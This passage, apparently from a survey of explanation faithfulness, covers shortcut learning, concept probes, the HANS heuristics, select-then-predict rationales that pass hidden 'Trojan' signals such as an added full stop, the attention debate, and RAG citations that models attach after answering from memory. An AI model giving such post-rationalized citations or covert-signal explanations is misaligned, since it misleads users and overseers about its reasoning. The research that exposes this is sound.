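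Stammer and colleagues then built a harder dataset from computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Scenes of one class always contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but its colour varies in the test images. A convolutional network scored 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images, and the grey cube caused most of its difficulty. Its heatmaps were vague, so Stammer and colleagues trained it again with a penalty for heatmaps that differed from the outlines of the relevant objects. The new heatmaps clearly marked the right objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. A heatmap that marks the cube satisfies the penalty even if the network is still using the cube's greyness to classify the scene. On a version with seven classes instead of three, the same penalty raised test accuracy from 84.5%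 to 89.3%, so correcting the location sometimes helps.

Other shortcuts have no location, such as the faint tint in Dembinsky and colleagues' test images. If a camera gave all the mug photographs a warm tint, a classifier could learn the tint, much as Clark and colleagues' networks learned overall lightness. Suppose its mug score is simply the average redness of the N pixels:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

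The gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so a gradient heatmap is flat. Input × gradient would highlight a red mug on a grey table, just as it highlighted the white mug on the dark table. The red mug's pixels would add the most to the score, but a red curtain of the same size would add just as much.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers from several fields. They found that classifiers for medical images depended especially on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Colour may well be legitimate evidence in a medical image.

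### Changing the property and keeping the region

To find out which property a network uses, researchers can leave the object where it is and change one property at a time. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture point to different classes. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

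Geirhos and colleagues counted the answers that matched the shape, nₛ, and those that matched the texture, nₜ, and ignored all other answers. The shape bias is

nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Shape bias, the share of counted cases in which the shape was chosen over the texture, was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9% of cases. The other three networks chose the texture in 57 to 83% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network's shape bias was 81%. Both ResNet-50s have the same architecture and can recognize an ordinary photograph of a cat, and a heatmap over the cat would be consistent with reliance on either shape or texture.

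Later researchers dispute how far these figures measure a preference for texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the repainted images have texture in the background as well as on the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. The textures also contain pieces of shape, and the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised it in other networks.

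Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a smoothing filter reduced the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. However, the changes were not equally strong. By their measurements, a similar filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. That difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% after the same shuffle, so the architecture alone does not determine how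 much a network depends on local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio itself, because a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on the list of permitted answers. When convolutional networks could choose among all ImageNet classes, they recognized the shape in 4% of the repainted images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one. People also had trouble with the images and often disagreed about which texture they were seeing.

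### Repainted and re-rendered objects

*From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests segmentation models, which are meant to outline the object a text prompt names, by changing one property at a time. An outline can have the same weakness as a heatmap, because it may fit an object perfectly even though the prompt names something else.

The researchers used an image generator to edit photographs while keeping the object's outline, and people discarded more than 95% of the results. The remaining 2,146 images fall into three groups. In 1,111 the object has a new surface, such as a suitcase with a giraffe pattern. In 593 it has new surroundings, such as a teddy bear in the snow. In the other 442 it is made of a new material, such as an aeroplane made of cloud. Each image comes with a correct prompt and a misleading one. The misleading prompt is "giraffe" for the suitcase,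 "polar bear" for the teddy bear and "real airplane" for the cloud aeroplane. The table gives the share of misleading prompts that each system accepted.

| System | Repainted surface | New surroundings | Re-rendered material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM 1 | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
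| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking the result | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

When SAM 3 accepted a misleading prompt, it nearly always outlined the edited object. For 37.8% of the re-rendered objects, it failed to find the object when given the correct prompt but outlined it when given the misleading one.

The difference between 10.3% and 66.3% makes sense if SAM 3 identifies objects largely by shape. Such a model would reject "giraffe" for a suitcase with a giraffe pattern, because the object is still shaped like a suitcase, but would accept "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like an aeroplane. This would be nearly the reverse of the texture preference that Geirhos and colleagues reported for older classifiers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

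The figure for re-rendered objects may partly reflect how models handle the wording of the prompt. People often call a crystal dove a dove, and the misleading prompt is wrong only because it asks for a "living dove". A model that recognizes doves but gives little weight to "living" would fail in the same way as one that cannot tell crystal from feathers. Liang and colleagues kept an image only if at least two of three reviewers agreed that the edit was reliable and made sense, but this check does not separate the two causes. Grounded SAM 2 has a simpler problem, which is that it accepted almost every prompt, correct or not.

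### Explanations that name the property

An explanation could name a property that a heatmap cannot show. Stammer and colleagues built a model in two stages. The first lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, material and colour, and the second classifies the scene from that list. Integrated gradients applied to the list can then give a high score to "grey" instead of to the cube's pixels. They could therefore add a rule against using grey, which raised test accuracy on the affected class from 53% to 84%. Someone has to decide in advance which properties belong on the list, and the first stage had learned them from labelled scenes. The explanation cannot show a shortcut that is not on the list.

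Other methods look for properties inside an ordinary network. Concept relevance propagation extends LRP by running the backward pass through one internal unit or group of units at a time. It produces a heatmap for each unit, along with example images that strongly activate it. If the examples for an important unit are all speckled objects of different shapes, the user can guess that the network responded to the glaze, though the user still has to supply the name "speckled".

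Concept activation vectors start from the name. A researcher collects images that contain a concept, such as a horse, and images that do not, and records the network's internal activations z for each. A linear classifier, called a probe, then learns a direction v and a threshold b such that

v · z + b > 0

for images with the concept. The researcher can test whether a small step along v raises the score of a class, and report that the class depends on "horse". This report is correct only if v stands for horses, and researchers commonly check that by measuring how accurately the probe classifies new images.

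Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that this check is weak. They trained probes for 148 concepts on the activations of a ResNet-50, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. For each concept, they then collected 50 false positives, such as images without a horse that the "horse" probe had classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to recognize those false positives, without using any images that contained the concept. On new images, the original probes detected the concept with an average accuracy of 81%, and the probes trained on false positives reached 74%, where chance is 50%.

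The directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated to activate the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation. The direction for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

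False positives may share real features with the concept, as a cow shares legs and a coat with a horse, so the 74% may not all come from the background. In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the background directly by cutting out the objects and placing them on random backgrounds. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Pasted images look unnatural, which could hurt even a good probe, but a fall almost to chance suggests that most of the accuracy had depended on the surroundings. An explanation based on such a direction might lead a user to think that a classifier relied on "horse" when it had relied on pasture.

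The directions still had some value. A step along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of cases. It raised the scores of most other classes in about half, as expected for an irrelevant concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes with outlines that showed where the concept was in each image. The best of these scored 73% on normal images and 61% on random backgrounds, so they depended less on the surroundings. However, an outline-trained probe for "car" seemed to respond to shiny metal.

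## Highlighted words that match human rationales

A highlighted word doesn't show which property of the word the model used. It could be the word's meaning, its place in the sentence, or only the fact that the same word appears somewhere else. Someone who marks "paid" as a reason for an answer is thinking about who paid whom, but a model's explanation may highlight the same word because it appears in two sentences.

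### Matching words between two sentences

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model can get this right with the crude rule of answering yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether models rely on such rules. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still gives yes, but the correct answer is no.

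The two premises contain exactly the same words. Highlights on "actor", "paid" and "judge" would look sensible for both, whether or not the model used the grammar. One of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested gets no information about word order, so it has to give both premises the same answer.

HANS covers three rules, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The counts come from MNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs used to train all four models.

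| The model answers yes if the hypothesis is | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs supporting the rule | MNLI pairs contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

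The models were nearly always right when the answer was yes. When the rules failed, the models mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors.

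*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several later chat models on HANS pairs, and their results varied widely. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly rejected 100% of the false pairs for the word-overlap rule, 73.5% for unbroken runs and 80% for grammatical units. LLaMA2-Chat-13B rejected 42%, 6% and 1%. These models are now old. A low score also does not always mean that a model is matching words. With three examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B accepted every HANS pair, true or false, but it also scored only 36% on ordinary pairs with three possible labels, so it was probably giving nearly everything the same answer.

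Yuan and colleagues also print an explanation that Gemini-Pro wrote. The premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and the hypothesis was that the professor made the recommendation. Gemini-Pro accepted the hypothesis, explaining that the two sentences were syntactically identical. Readers can see that this is false by checking the premise. Highlights on "professor", "recommended" and "bankers" would have looked reasonable without revealing the mistake.

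A model may not use every word pattern that predicts a label in its training data. In MNLI, for example, "never" is associated with contradictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose such patterns and kept those that reliably predicted a label. It then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. The test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Both were trained on MNLI, but RoBERTa did not depend on the contradiction patterns that BERT used. A highlight on a negation word could therefore be faithful for BERT but unfaithful for RoBERTa.

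### Choosing evidence by overlap

Word matching can also lead a model to pick sentences from a long passage that look like good evidence. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) studied MultiRC, a set of reading questions that each require at least two sentences of the passage. The model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The paper used a version of BERT that processes each sentence separately, together with the question and the proposed answer, and bases its judgement on the sentence that gives the highest confidence. The selected sentence is faithful in that no other sentence can influence that judgement.

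Nobody told this model which sentences were evidence. If cᵢ is its confidence for sentence i and ℓᵢ is its prediction error there, training minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident sentence. The weights add up to 1, so the model reduces its total error by being confident about sentences from which it predicts well.

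The single-sentence model reached 66.8% accuracy, against 67.7% for BERT with the full passage, although one sentence should never have been enough. The selected sentences tended to share words with the question and the proposed answer. When the model accepted an answer, overlap with that answer mattered most. Glockner and colleagues then imitated the selection with a simple score:

r = 0.4q + 1.0a

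Here q is the number of words a sentence shares with the question, and a is the number it shares with the answer. In one MultiRC example, the question is what we are seeing when we see lightning, and the proposed answer is "The discharge of electrons". The evidence is "Eventually the electrons are discharged. This is what we see as lightning." Counting only exact matches of content words, the first sentence shares "electrons" with the answer and scores 1.0. The second shares "see" and "lightning" with the question and scores 0.8. The formula selects the first sentence, which is real evidence, without representing what lightning is.

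A logistic regression given only the two overlap counts for the selected sentence had an average F1 of 58.1 over the two labels. BERT scored 67.3, and always choosing the more common label scored 36.3. This doesn't prove that BERT counts matching words, because relevant sentences naturally share words with the question. But the regression also did best on the questions that all three trained copies of the single-sentence model solved, scoring 69.7 on those and 28.8 on the questions that none of them solved.

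A model may need no evidence to reject a wrong answer. When Glockner and colleagues deleted the human-marked evidence from the passages, ordinary BERT still rejected 82% of the wrong answers but accepted only 28% of the correct ones, so it seems to reject an answer by default when it finds no support for it. The single-sentence model still had to select a sentence, which belonged to the human evidence for 79% of the correct answers it accepted but only 36% of the wrong answers it rejected. Training on human-marked evidence raised the share for wrong answers to 80%, even though the model could reject those answers without that evidence.

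### Finding the passage and understanding it

A model can also find the right passage and misunderstand it. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, designed multiple-choice questions that distinguish this from other mistakes. Each question has a critical span, the part of the text a reader needs to answer it, and four answers:

- A is correct.
- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
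- C refers to a different part of the text, the distractor span.
- D sounds plausible but has no support in the text.

One paragraph is about a dispute over Bolivians' right to chew coca leaves, and the question asks for the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs. The correct answer, A, is regulating international drugs policy. Answer B is discussing whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew the leaves. Highlighting the critical span would look equally right whether someone chose A or B.

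For the OneStopQA dataset, Berzak and colleagues wrote 486 questions about 30 Guardian articles, each at three levels of difficulty. They retrained RoBERTa for each condition in the table, leaving out the same part of the input during training and testing. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Reader | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full input | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa, critical span only | 87.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
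| RoBERTa, no critical span | 41.1 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RoBERTa, no question | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| People online | 80.7 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| People in the laboratory | 95.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

With the full input, almost two thirds of RoBERTa's errors were B answers. If software highlighted the critical span every time RoBERTa chose A or B, the highlight would look right for 95% of the questions, but almost one in ten of those answers would be wrong. RoBERTa also chose B for 19% of the questions when it had no passage, so choosing B does not prove that it found the critical span. Still, most of its success depended on that span, since its accuracy fell from 86% to 41% when the span was missing.

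RoBERTa also answered 69% of the questions correctly when it was shown only the passage and the answer options. The correct answer in OneStopQA is always stated in the passage or follows from it, so a model can often find it by choosing the option that fits the passage best. A correct answer with the correct span highlighted is therefore weak evidence that the model connected either one to the question.

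Simple word matching works poorly on this test. A method that finds the stretch of text with the most matching words scored 28%, where chance is 25%. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) confirms that OneStopQA questions share fewer words with their passages than questions in the widely used SQuAD dataset do.

RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) compared the evidence that GPT-4o and other language models selected for reading questions with the evidence experts selected. The models chose fewer sentences, often only one. Their precision was higher than their recall, so the sentences they chose usually looked right, but they missed others that the experts considered necessary. A model may still have used a sentence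 that it did not list.

### Models that select words and then predict

One response to these problems is the two-part design that Jacovi and Goldberg tested, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had introduced in 2016. The selector marks each word of the text x with 1 or 0 in a mask M, and the predictor receives only the words marked 1:

ŷ = predictor(M ⊙ x)

Training rewards correct predictions and adds two penalties, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, set them out:

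λ₁ |(1/l) Σₜ Mₜ − s| + λ₂ Σₜ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

The first penalty keeps the selected share of the l words close to a target s. The second counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours unbroken phrases. Training does not require people to mark the right words.

As the test with word positions suggested, the selector's choice of words can still give the predictor the label.

Suppose a film review contains the phrase "a warm and funny film", followed by a full stop, and a person marks those five words as the rationale. The selector returns the same five words. If the review is positive, it also returns the full stop, and if the review is negative, it leaves the full stop out. The predictor can then ignore the words entirely:

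| Text passed to the predictor | Answer |
|---|---|
| "a warm and funny film" with full stop | Positive |
| "a warm and funny film" without full stop | Negative |
| "a slow and clumsy film" with full stop | Positive |
| "a slow and clumsy film" without full stop | Negative |

On a negative review, the selection matches the human rationale exactly and token F1 is 1. On a positive review, five of the six selected tokens are correct, so precision is 5/6 and recall is 1. This gives

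F1 = 2 × (5/6) × 1 / (5/6 + 1) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The average over both kinds of review is therefore at least 0.91, even though the full stop determines every answer. The penalties hardly discourage this, because extending a phrase by one token adds no new start or stop and changes the selected share of a 100-token review by one percentage point.

The selector could have inferred the label from any part of the review. If positive reviews end with the tag "staff pick", the selector can detect the tag, add the full stop to the highlight and leave the tag out. The predictor's answer then depends on the tag, even though the predictor never receives it.

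Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlighted text carries information in a way readers would not expect. The signal might be the positions of the words or an arbitrary feature such as the number of commas. A selector can also signal one class by selecting no words typical of the other classes.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested for arbitrary signals by predicting a model's decisions from only the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens. For Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews, counts from the full text predicted 51% of decisions and counts from the highlighted text predicted 58%, where chance was 50%. This increase is modest, and a selector that chose words only for their meaning might cause some of it if words of praise tend to appear near different punctuation from words of criticism. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing in the design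 prevents the predictor from using such signals.

A selector can mislead without using a code. In another of their examples, an invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to select words that people would mark. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then passes on "disappointed", which the predictor uses in its ordinary meaning. The highlight matches what a person would mark, but the answer would be positive if the film were about Hawaii.

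Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the predictor answer first, from the full text. The selector then has to find words from which the same predictor gives the same answer. The selector can no longer influence the answer, so it cannot pass on a hidden label. In the Iran example, "disappointed" could still pass this check, because that word alone may produce a negative answer. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this limit and claim only that the highlighted words support the answer, not that they include everything the model used.

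### Shortcuts that the selector adds

Some shortcuts are already in the data. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that says a film "received a lukewarm response". A select-then-predict model may highlight this phrase because it often accompanies negative reviews, even though it reports other people's opinions and not the reviewer's reasons. To find such shortcuts, the paper's method flags any run of three or more words that the model selected but that are not in the human rationales. This finds the lukewarm response but would miss the added full stop, which is a single token.

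The full stop is also different because it says nothing about the label until the selector gets involved. Liu and colleagues express this with probabilities. Suppose half the reviews are positive and every review contains full stops. Then

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(positive | the selector passes on a full stop) = 1

Removing every shortcut from the dataset would not prevent this. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a set of beer reviews after other researchers had removed the known shortcuts. For a review that was positive about the beer's appearance, the model selected only a full stop and correctly predicted "positive". They chose this example because it was striking, and its highlight would not have fooled anyone. The five-word example shows how the same signal could go unnoticed next to a sensible phrase.

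One experiment trained a selector only to satisfy the two penalties, so it picked about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment. The 58% may be an underestimate, since the second predictor had not trained on fragments. More importantly, the first predictor's 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, because it had learned accidental patterns in its training fragments rather than a code shared with the selector that works on any review.

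Their second test is closer to the full-stop example. They trained another selector, the attacker, to choose words from a review that would make the predictor give the opposite label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. The attack should be harder if the predictor depends on words of praise, because the attacker then has to find praise in a negative review. The attacks succeeded very often against the standard model. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it received the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to about 50%.

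A successful attack does not prove that the predictor used a meaningless signal, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism. If a review says that a beer looks poor but tastes good, the attacker might select the remark about taste. Liu and colleagues argue that when the question is about appearance, discouraging the predictor from using such a remark is also useful.

Their method also made the highlights agree better with human rationales. When the models selected about 10% of each review, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. The hotel model's accuracy was 97.5% before the change and 97.0% after it, so its poor highlights could not have been detected from its accuracy. The increase in F1 doesn't prove that the hidden signals are gone, because a highlight can score 0.91 even when the model's answer depends on a full stop. The attack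 test is better evidence, though a different attacker might find signals that this one missed.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many text models compute their own score for each word, called an attention weight. In a simple classifier of this kind, the model represents each word i by a vector hᵢ and gives it a weight αᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum

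c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

Researchers often coloured words by their attention weights and presented the result as an explanation. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In classifiers that processed text in both directions before applying attention, the weights usually agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of a trained model fixed and searched for very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In a negative film review, they could move the weight from "waste" to uninformative words with hardly any change in the output. They argued that if both sets of weights give the same answer, researchers cannot present the original set as the reason for it.

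A two-word review, "dull film", shows how this can happen. Suppose each vector is a single number and negative values count towards a negative review. If "dull" has the value −1 and "film" has 0, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give c = −0.9, and swapping them gives −0.1, so the weights matter. But a model that processes the words in context may have carried the information from "dull" over to "film", so that both values are −1. Then c is −1 whatever the weights are. A high weight on "film" would mean that the model used the vector at that position, even though the information in it came from the word "dull".

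Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights afterwards creates a combination that training never produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched for replacement weights separately for each text, which gave them far more freedom than a real model has. And finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, unless an explanation must be unique.

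Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed stricter tests. On some datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains anything. In another test, they used the attention weights from a trained model in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The learned weights generally helped this network more than equal weights did. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. The weights from those models helped the simpler network much less, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the individual words.

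The two papers disagree mainly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results support using attention as a clue to which words are informative for a task. But useful weights do not show whether the answer would have changed without a particular word, which someone checking for a shortcut needs to know. A year later, Glockner and colleagues described attention as heavily used but insufficient. Other researchers have tested attention on texts with a planted cue word, so they know in advance which word the weights should mark.

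## Citations the language model did not use

A citation in a chatbot's answer presents a whole passage, rather than a few highlighted words, as the reason for a sentence. Many systems produce these citations through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and numbers them. The language model receives the question and the passages, then writes an answer with numbered markers that refer to them.

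A reader can open the cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence. This doesn't show where the sentence came from, because the model also remembers many facts from its training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin", and its citation can come about in three ways:

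| Where the answer came from | Document cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Memory; the model then found a document that agrees | 1 | Yes | No |
| Memory; the model then found a document containing "Berlin" | 2 | No | No |

An answer that cites document 1 looks the same whether the model read the fact there or remembered it. Wallat and colleagues use "post-rationalization" for answering first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. They call the citation of a document for a statement faithful if

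- the document is among those the model retrieved,
- the document supports the statement, and
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

They also give two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either. The first condition is hard to test from outside, because a model that repeats its old statement may have switched to memory.

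A correct citation may be good enough for a reader who checks the passage carefully, since the passage supports the fact whether or not the model used it. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are complex and many readers will trust the citation without being able to check it.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant material on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The test has three steps:

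1. The model answers the question with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them.
3. The model answers the same question again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give a clear example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

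When Wallat and colleagues inserted copied text into a relevant passage that Command R+ had not cited, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random passages. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", so adding it did not turn the passage into evidence.

The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. This figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It also leaves out the 30 to 37% of cases in which the copied statement did not reappear in the new answer.

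### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtracted the rate at which it would have done so:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

When the altered passage is one that the model retrieved but did not cite, the second probability is zero by construction. Removing the words restores the original input, and the researchers ran the model so that the same input always gives the same output. For this version of the test, the raw rate and the attributable rate are the same:

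| Dataset | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

RAGTruth has longer answers and text from a different source, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its low rate.

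Khan and Bhuyan needed new runs for the control only when they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. With the planted words, the rate was 79 to 90%. Without the control, that rate would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization, even though planting the words had lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points.

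They then counted only citations attached to the sentence the words came from. The control rate fell to almost zero, and the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the copied statement itself, so their 55% figure may not have the same fault.

It is unclear why Command R+'s rate was so much higher than Qwen's. Khan and Bhuyan included cases in which the copied words did not reappear, while Wallat and colleagues left them out. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Wallat and colleagues' 57% would still be 36 to 40% if they had included those cases and none had counted as a moved citation. The models, prompts and copied words also differed. Command R+ writes an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which might make it more likely to fit sources to a finished answer.

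### Agents trained to answer correctly

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents, which look up information in several steps before answering. Their developers trained them from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer matched a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training had also made their citations more faithful. They compared each agent with the model it started from:

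difference = attributable rate of the agent − attributable rate of the original model

A negative difference means that fewer citations followed the planted words. The differences ranged from −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points over the four datasets for Search-R1 and from −1.6 to +0.8 for ReSearch, and none was statistically significant. R-Search was slightly worse than the original model on every dataset, but only the difference on RAGTruth was significant (5.9% against 2.9%).

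The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, that would be a drop in the rate from 14% to 7%, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of training that prevented a quarter of the moved citations.

The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves, as they normally would. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two models' citations came from slightly different sets of questions. The null result is still unsurprising, because training did not directly reward the agents for citing the right passage.

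### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger case, the original citation pointed to an article that supported the answer. The model may have read the answer there or remembered it, and the second run does not show which. It might have taken the answer from the article both times and attached the wrong number the second time. The test shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, much as word overlap influenced which sentences smaller text models selected. This makes the original citation weaker evidence of where the answer came from, but does not prove it unfaithful.

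Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words once they were planted there. In their example, the passage mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a hasty reader might take as support. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. Wallat and colleagues also note that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

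A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the model used the document. A model that remembers the capital of Germany may cite document 1 every time because that document best matches the answer. The rate of moved citations therefore doesn't estimate the share of unfaithful citations or set an upper limit on it.

When two passages both support an answer, the way they are presented can also affect which one a search system cites. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies this effect but does not claim that the citation shows which passage the system relied on.

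van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the source of citations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran each question once with a relevant one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. Let D be the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The effect of copying values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

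(D after copying − D in the irrelevant run) / (D in the relevant run − D in the irrelevant run)

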